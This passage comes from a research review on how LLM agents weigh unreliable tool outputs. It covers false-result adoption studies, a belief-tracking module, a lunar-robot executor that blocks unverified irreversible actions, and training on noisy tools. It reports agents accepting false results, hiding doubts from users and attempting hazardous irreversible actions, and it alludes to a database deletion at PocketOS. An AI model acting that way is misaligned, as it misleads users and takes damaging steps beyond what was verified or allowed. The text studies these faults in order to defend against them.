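Accuracy with the code executor stayed close to 100% throughout. Telling the models to compare outputs with their prior knowledge reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made them reject some correct outputs. For search, this instruction lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were correct and lowered adoption by 7.8 points when they were false. Even if every avoided error became a correct answer, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if about 30% or more of the agent's searches returned false answers.

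Yang and colleagues prefer the instruction to verify conflicts, which had almost no effect on accuracy when tool outputs were correct. It might work better in practice than in their search test, where the agent had no accurate source to consult.

They also attached labels to the search results and told the models to take them into account. A "Low" reliability label reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, while a "High" label left it nearly unchanged at 74.9%. Naming Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X as the source lowered adoption to between 71% and 72%.

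Training the models did not help much either. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on successful runs, including runs in which an agent resisted false results. For GPT-OSS-20B, this raised adoption of false results from 68.8% to 78.6% and lowered accuracy when the results were correct from 94.5% to 85.6%. Training on pairs of responses, with the resistant one marked as better, reduced adoption in all three models, but by at most 4.7 percentage points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers reduced adoption in one model and raised it slightly in the other two.

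The last remedy changed the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In runs with the code executor, a simple classifier used these numbers to distinguish correct results from false ones with almost no mistakes. It may have relied partly on superficial differences, because distorting a whole number usually turns it into a decimal. Yang and colleagues then shifted the activations in the direction associated with false results. The models generally adopted fewer false results, but they did not always replace them with the right ones. Only Qwen3-30B improved clearly, and the strongest shift made all three models less accurate when the tool was correct.

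### Were the agents wrong to trust their tools?

An agent that reasons well can still have a high adoption rate. Suppose a search tool is right 95% of the time, a model is right 55% of the time without it, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds favor the tool by 0.95 × 0.45 to 0.55 × 0.05, or about 16 to 1, so the model should accept the tool's answer. If it always did, it would be right 95% of the time in ordinary use, but in Yang and colleagues' test, where every relevant output is false, its adoption and override rates would both be 100%.

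This objection also applies to the override rate. The rate covers questions that the model would have answered correctly, but the model doesn't know in advance which ones those are. Even a model that gets 93% of arithmetic problems right should normally defer to a program that is right 99% of the time. The ordinary pattern of adoption is also partly sensible. Models adopted false answers more often on questions where the facts change quickly. They also adopted the sub-agent's false claims more often when the paper was published after the models' training data ended. In both cases, the model had less reason to rely on its own knowledge.

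A model can be much more confident about one question than another. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that tools do damage mainly when the model's own support for its answer is stronger than the support it could expect from the tool. If that internal support is a good guide to accuracy, the model should keep its answer in these cases, however good the tool is on average.

Trust in a normally reliable tool also can't justify accepting an absurd output, because a report that improbable should mainly reduce the agent's trust in the source, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model. In PlanBench-XL, Liu and colleagues give the example of a tool that returns "tuna" as the status of a refund. Yang and colleagues replaced some search answers with the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. The models still adopted 12.6% of these, though they adopted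 plausible ones much more often. When the code executor's results were wrong by a factor of between 2 and 101, the models adopted 24.5%.

A third type of false search answer used invented names and impossible numbers, such as the year 54543. Models adopted 36.9% of these answers. This result is harder to interpret because an impossible year should make an agent suspicious, but an unfamiliar name could belong to someone who took office after the model's training ended.

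The models' responses to reliability labels are stronger evidence that they weigh search results poorly. When Yang and colleagues labelled the results with a reliability of 0.10, the models adopted 71.5% of the false answers, compared with 73.7% when the label was 0.95. Such a large drop in stated reliability should have changed more of their answers, because the models could answer between 38% and 68% of the questions without searching. Even a weak source may offer the best available guess when a model knows nothing about a question.

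The objection also doesn't excuse agents that fail to adapt after repeated errors. In Ye's test, the tools returned explicit errors, so an agent that kept calling only those tools had no reason to expect them to work. The test doesn't show how agents would respond to repeated false values, which are harder to recognize. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that older models fail to adapt. GPT-4o could score 52.7 from memory, but it scored 2.8 after a series of irrelevant passages that should have led it to stop searching.

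Keeping doubts from the user is the hardest behaviour to defend. Accepting a tool's answer may be the best choice even when the model has calculated a different one, but the model can usually mention the conflict in one sentence. The user may be about to act on the answer and may be able to check it.

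## Methods that make language-model agents weigh evidence

In Yang and colleagues' tests, verification prompts and reliability labels made models only slightly more resistant to false tool outputs. Other researchers have moved the weighing of evidence out of the model, restricted what the model may do with an unchecked assumption, or trained models with faulty tools.

### Why a text log is not a belief

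Suppose an agent is playing the tiger game and its prompt lists every report so far. In one game it has heard "left, right, left", in another "right, left, left", and in a third only "left". If listening is 85% accurate, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85 in all three games, so the best action is the same. But a language model chooses its next words based on the text of the prompt, which differs in each game, so it may listen again in one and open a door in another. Rewording a report can also change what it does.

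The order of the reports doesn't matter here because the tiger stays where it is. If it could move between reports, later reports should count for more. An agent therefore has to know when order matters, and a log doesn't contain that information.

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) make the general argument that nothing in a language model forces it to act the same way on two histories that lead to the same belief. A longer context window or more step-by-step reasoning gives the model more text but doesn't guarantee that it calculates the belief.

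Models can also get simple facts wrong when the log contains them. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a formal description of a building and the agent's position in it as the agent explored. In one configuration, DeepSeek-Flash averaged 1.59 failed attempts per problem, and in an average of 1.52 of these the description put the agent in the wrong room. The model had typically copied the starting room, although the log contained the agent's later moves.

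### A separate module that computes the belief

Chattopadhayay and Halder, two independent researchers, propose in their preprint to keep the belief outside the model. Their Belief-State Engine is a short program that repeats this loop:

1. It receives the agent's last action and the resulting report.
2. It updates the belief with the usual prediction and correction steps for a POMDP.
3. It writes a new prompt that lists the states and their current probabilities, with a fixed description of the actions and rewards.
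4. The model picks an action from this prompt alone. It never receives the log of earlier actions and reports.

If a report has zero probability under the observation model, the engine records the event for a human operator and carries on with a preset belief.

The main experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 40 rounds of the tiger problem. One comparison agent, called "reactive", received only the latest report. Another kept a summary of its beliefs in its own words.

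| Agent | Rounds with the right door | Average number of listens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
| Summary in words | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
| Belief-State Engine | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | +3.1 |

Both comparison agents opened a door on their first turn in every round, based on the one 85% accurate report they had at the start. The agent with the engine usually listened first. The engine's standard prompt instructs the model to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward, which in this problem means listening until the belief that one door is right exceeds 0.90. An agent following this rule exactly would need about 1.7 more reports on average, find the right door 97% of the time and earn about 5.0 per round.

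The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The 95% confidence interval for the engine's average reward runs from −4.4 to 8.2, which includes zero and overlaps with the interval for the other agents. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same configuration again for 25 rounds, the engine found the right door in 21 of them and its average reward was −9.2.

The researchers had planned to test an agent with a growing log, an agent that reasoned step by step, and the classical planners QMDP and POMCP, but ran none of them because of the cost. The results therefore don't show that a computed belief is better than a log. They also don't show that the language model is useful here, because once the engine has computed the belief, one line of code could apply the 0.90 threshold. To check whether each agent acted consistently, the researchers looked for tiger rounds with different histories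 but the same belief, and found none. They also ran a second task, a red-team attack graph.

Three further tests each changed one part of the system, with 25 rounds per test:

- Without the correction step, the belief never moved from 0.5. The agent listened until time ran out in 23 rounds and found the right door in one.
- Without the prediction step, it found the right door in 23 rounds. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so this step had almost nothing to do.
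- With more randomness in the model's choices, it found the right door in 21 rounds, the same as the unchanged system.

No test used a wrong observation model. The researchers planned a test with a wrong prior but didn't run it, and they acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if the model of the environment is wrong.

Hiding the log could make a wrong model harder to detect. Suppose the engine's model sets the accuracy of listening at 85% when the true figure is 65%. Two reports then agree 54.5% of the time instead of the expected 74.5%. An agent with access to the log could notice that the reports contradict each other too often, but an agent that receives only the final probabilities can't. The engine's alarm doesn't help because it is triggered only by reports that have zero probability under the model. A designer could solve this by making the accuracy of listening part of the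 state, as with any source of unknown reliability, but would then need a prior for it.

Even if the engine's model is correct, Chattopadhayay and Halder prove only that the agent's choices depend on its belief, not that the language model uses that belief to choose well. The engine also needs the full list of states and all the error rates before it starts, which is feasible for a problem with two doors but not for most office work.

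### A contingent planner around an untrusted model

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* describes a system that needs no probabilities. A language model proposes repairs and deliveries at a simulated Moon base, and a separate program, the executor, decides which of its proposed actions the robot may carry out. The system starts from the standard definition of contingent planning and changes four assumptions that fail at the base:

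| Standard assumption | What goes wrong at the base | How the system handles it |
|---|---|---|
| The description of the initial state is true | Inventory records go out of date | The executor never treats an inventory entry as known |
| Actions have their intended effects | Grasps and resets sometimes fail | Sensor checks mark each effect as verified, refuted or unverified, and an unverified effect becomes unknown |
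| Sensing is instantaneous | Reading a serial plate takes 5.7 seconds, and approval from Earth takes about five minutes | The executor finds the quickest set of checks that meets the deadlines |
| The agent can always recover | Removing a module from a live power unit ruins its connector | Irreversible actions have to pass a stricter test |

The executor allows a reversible action unless one of the action's preconditions is known to be false, but it allows an irreversible action only if every precondition is known to be true.

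For example, suppose a power unit has failed, the spare module on record is broken, and the only good modules are in live units. The robot can try resetting the unit without checking anything, because a wrong guess only wastes time. If the model then proposes taking a module from a live unit, the executor holds the action and asks operators on Earth for approval. If they refuse, or Earth will set below the horizon before their reply can arrive, the executor stops and reports which action it can't safely perform.

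As in CaMeL, ordinary code enforces the rule, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the language model. If the sensor readings are true, the system can't take an irreversible action based on a false precondition, however wrong the model's plan or the inventory is. In 21,000 simplified simulations with true readings, the system took no hazardous action, even when every inventory entry was false. With an alternative rule that allowed any action not known to be unsafe, it took a hazardous action in about 7% of trials.

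In 58 more detailed simulations, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash proposed an irreversible action with an unchecked precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The executor withheld all 23. In 36 runs under the permissive rule, the robot carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. In six of those eight, it tried to put cargo on an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the robot couldn't pick it up.

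Requiring verification before every action would also be safe, but slower. The median run under that rule took 1.50 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.10 for the mixed rule. The strict rule could also leave the robot stuck. A robot holding an unidentified item needs an empty gripper to read serial plates, but it can't put the item down until it knows that a stand is free. The mixed rule lets it try a stand without knowing that.

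Checks can still cause long delays if they come at the wrong point in the model's plan. In one delivery, a 5.7-second plate reading delayed the robot by about eight minutes because the robot had already picked up the cargo and had to put it back first. The reported times exclude the model's thinking, which took a median of 744 seconds per run.

The guarantee depends on true readings, so the researchers also tested false ones. The mixed rule produced no hazardous action in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%. At a 10% error rate, it produced a hazardous action in 4 of 1,000 trials. In the detailed simulations, 0.72% of readings were false, but the rate was 4.69% for the camera check of whether the gripper was holding something.

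These trials used independent errors, so they don't show how the system would handle a persistent one, such as a shadow that hides the same object every time. The rule also doesn't depend on the stakes. If 10% of stands are occupied and a check misses the occupant 0.57% of the time, the robot will attempt about 6 bad handovers in 10,000, whether it is carrying a crate of food or an irreplaceable part. A probabilistic planner could require a second check for the irreplaceable part.

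### When to commit to a plan

The lunar robot guesses when an error would do little harm and checks otherwise. Huang and colleagues measured more directly what an agent loses by guessing, using a game where it must reach a coin in a nine-room building. The agent knows which room has the coin but not how the rooms connect. A conservative agent uses only connections it has observed and extends its plan as it explores. An aggressive agent fills in the missing connections with guesses, plans the whole route and replans when a move fails.

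In some runs, the aggressive agents also received statistics about the buildings, such as that room 3 is directly west of room 8 in 83% of them. The agents worked in two ways. Either the model wrote the plan itself, or it wrote a formal description that a classical planner solved. These are the averages per problem for three models over 100 problems:

| Who plans | What the plan relies on | Problems solved | Failed attempts | Model calls |
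|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Observed facts only | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Language model | Guesses | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Language model | Guesses with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Classical planner | Observed facts only | 91% | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| Classical planner | Guesses | 91% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Classical planner | Guesses with statistics | 90% | 2.1 | 3.3 |

When the language model planned without statistics, guessing saved about 0.6 calls per problem and caused about 2.8 more failures, so it was worthwhile only if a failure was less than about a fifth as bad as an extra call. With statistics, guessing saved 1.8 calls and caused 1.5 more failures, so it was worthwhile if a failure was less than about 1.2 times as bad as an extra call. In this game a failed move leaves the agent where it was, but in other tasks it could break something.

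Huang and colleagues also found that the models treated the statistics almost as facts when writing formal descriptions. This can be reasonable, because the formal language can't express "83% likely" and a complete plan has to assume something. But a route that relies on three independent connections, each 83% likely, has only a 57% chance of working.

A clearer mistake is to keep an assumption after evidence has refuted it. With the statistics, Gemini-3-Flash failed by contradicting a known fact 0.79 times per problem, up from 0.47 without them. In some of these cases, it had observed that a likely connection was missing but still included it in its next description. A program that applied Bayes' rule to an exact observation would have given that connection a probability of zero. Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the test buildings, so the results don't measure how much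 harm wrong statistics would do.

Another kind of agent started by guessing and became conservative after a certain number of failures. When the language model wrote the plan, this reduced failures and needed about as many calls as guessing throughout. When the model wrote a formal description instead, the results were mixed, and with DeepSeek-Flash, switching failed more often than either guessing or being conservative throughout.

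They advise guessing when information is reliable and failures are minor, and being conservative when failures are serious. They suggest guessing in web navigation, for example, because the agent can undo a wrong click. But the same website may have a "buy" button, so deciding whether to guess for each action, as the lunar executor does, is safer than deciding once for the whole task.

### Training on faulty tools

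Developers can also train the model itself to cope with faults. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, use reinforcement learning for this. Their method, NoisyAgent, adds ambiguous, inconsistent or rambling user messages, and tool results that are missing, incomplete, misleading or padded:

1. The model makes 64 attempts at each task, at first without any added faults.
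2. The researchers add faults to some of the attempts, up to half of them.
3. They compare each attempt only with others in the same condition, so a good attempt with a broken tool doesn't look poor beside an easy one.
4. When the success rate with faults comes within 5 percentage points of the rate without them, they make the faults harder and more common.

The table gives the average success rate over six customer-service, delivery and travel domains. The tasks with faults come from AgentNoiseBench, and those without faults come from the benchmarks it is based on.

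| Model | Training | Tasks with faults | Tasks without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 14.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Without faults | 22.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | With faults | 25.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | None added | 21.5% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Without faults | 27.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | With faults | 32.1% | 37.7% |

Training with faults did not reduce performance on ordinary tasks, and the averages rose slightly. It also narrowed the gap between the two columns by over a third. But ordinary training accounted for more than half of the improvement on faulty tasks, so some of the apparent robustness is greater skill.

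Mixing attempts with and without faults was essential. On delivery tasks with faults, the smaller model succeeded 21.5% of the time after training with the full method, 16.0% after training without faults, and 13.25% after training with faults in every attempt, barely above the untrained model's 11.75%.

The teams behind AgentNoiseBench and the training overlap, and the benchmark contains much the same kinds of fault as the training. Although the benchmark's tasks were new to the model, a good score doesn't show that the model could handle kinds of fault that weren't in its training.

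Adding faults at random also makes it hard to tell skill from luck. If a tool happens to recover on the next call, an agent that always retries looks robust. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes in advance what the agent can do about a fault. In some tasks, retrying can work. In others, one tool stays blocked and the agent has to switch to an equivalent. In the rest, every route is blocked and the agent should stop and pass the problem on.

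They tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, with faults possible on about 40% of calls. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. Ordinary test scores did not reliably predict the size of the fall. On one set of retail tasks, faults reduced Qwen3-4B's success rate from 71.9% to 25.2%, but MiniMax-M2.5's only from 71.0% to 61.3%.

The researchers then compared reinforcement learning with what they call *Bayesian Tool Memory*. This is a text in the prompt that gives, for each tool and type of error, an estimate of how often agents eventually recovered from it. It also lists equivalent tools and gives rules for when to retry, verify or stop. These are the results on 402 retail tasks that the researchers had kept out of the training:

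| Model | Method | No faults | Faults, standard tools | Faults, extra tools available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Neither | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Training | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Both | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 58.3% | 33.3% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Memory | 57.2% | 39.3% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Training | 56.8% | 37.4% | 42.2% |
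| Qwen3-8B | Both | 59.4% | 41.4% | 44.6% |

With standard tools, the combination recovered slightly less than half of what the 4B model had lost to faults. Neither method had much effect on tasks without faults.

The memory helped more than reliability labels had in Yang and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that it includes guidance on what to do next as well as how far to trust a tool. Another is that six of the nine kinds of fault are obvious, such as timeouts, while Yang and colleagues used only plausible false values. Training contributed more for false values than for several of the obvious faults.

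Two features of the test make these results hard to apply directly. After each task, the memory received the benchmark's record of whether the agent had succeeded, which a deployed agent may never learn. The scores also exclude tasks in which every route was blocked, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly. An agent would therefore lose no points for continuing when it should have stopped.

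The trained 4B model improved only slightly in new domains. Its success rate in the presence of faults rose by 2.7 percentage points on airline tasks and by 1.5 on a function-calling benchmark. When the researchers added a memory written for the new domain, the gains rose to 9.0 and 5.0 points. These tests changed the domain but kept the same kinds of fault, so they don't show how the model would handle new kinds of fault.

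### Explicit probabilities or learned behaviour

Explicit probabilities are useful because people can inspect and correct them. Suppose an update to the backup tool raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. In a system like the Belief-State Engine, a developer can change that number, and if a wrong deletion loses 1,000, the agent no longer deletes a database after only one "complete" message. In a trained model, the developer can't look up the error rate the model is acting on, and changing its behaviour may require new training and new tests.

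But if nobody notices the update, the explicit system keeps using the old rate and deletes the database. A trained model might treat an odd-looking message as unreliable even though nobody wrote a rule for it. It might also accept the message, and a developer can find out which only by testing the model.

Explicit models also quickly become unmanageable. A power repair at the lunar base involves 355 facts, each true or false, which gives about 10¹⁰⁷ possible states. The Belief-State Engine stores a probability for every state, so it couldn't represent this problem directly. The lunar system avoids this by recording each fact only as true, false or unknown, but it can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 30% one.

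The Bench2Robust experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, although its memory combines explicit estimates with human-written rules. With standard tools, the memory raised the 4B model's success rate by 16.8 points and training raised it by 6.3. For the 8B model, the memory added 6.0 points and training added 4.1, and with extra tools available, training did slightly better than the memory. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues also used the memory during training, so the trained model had benefited from explicit advice even when tested without the memory. All the trained models in these two studies are much smaller than current leading models, which may need less help.

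In these studies, explicit information helped most when people had described the likely faults correctly. Few tests covered what happens when that description is wrong. Chattopadhayay and Halder gave their engine the true error rates, and Huang and colleagues gave their agents accurate statistics. The lunar researchers did plant false records and readings, and their system handled these because it treated records as guesses and checked again before any irreversible step.

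The lunar system also shows how the approaches can work together. In six of its missions, the executor had no facts that explained the fault, such as a link between a closed shutter and an overheating unit. The language model worked out a repair in all 18 standard runs, while the executor applied its fixed rule to irreversible actions. A company could divide the work on its databases the same way, letting the model investigate freely but requiring preconditions to be verified before a deletion.

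Someone still has to think of the right preconditions. One that required only an existing backup would not have blocked the deletion at PocketOS.
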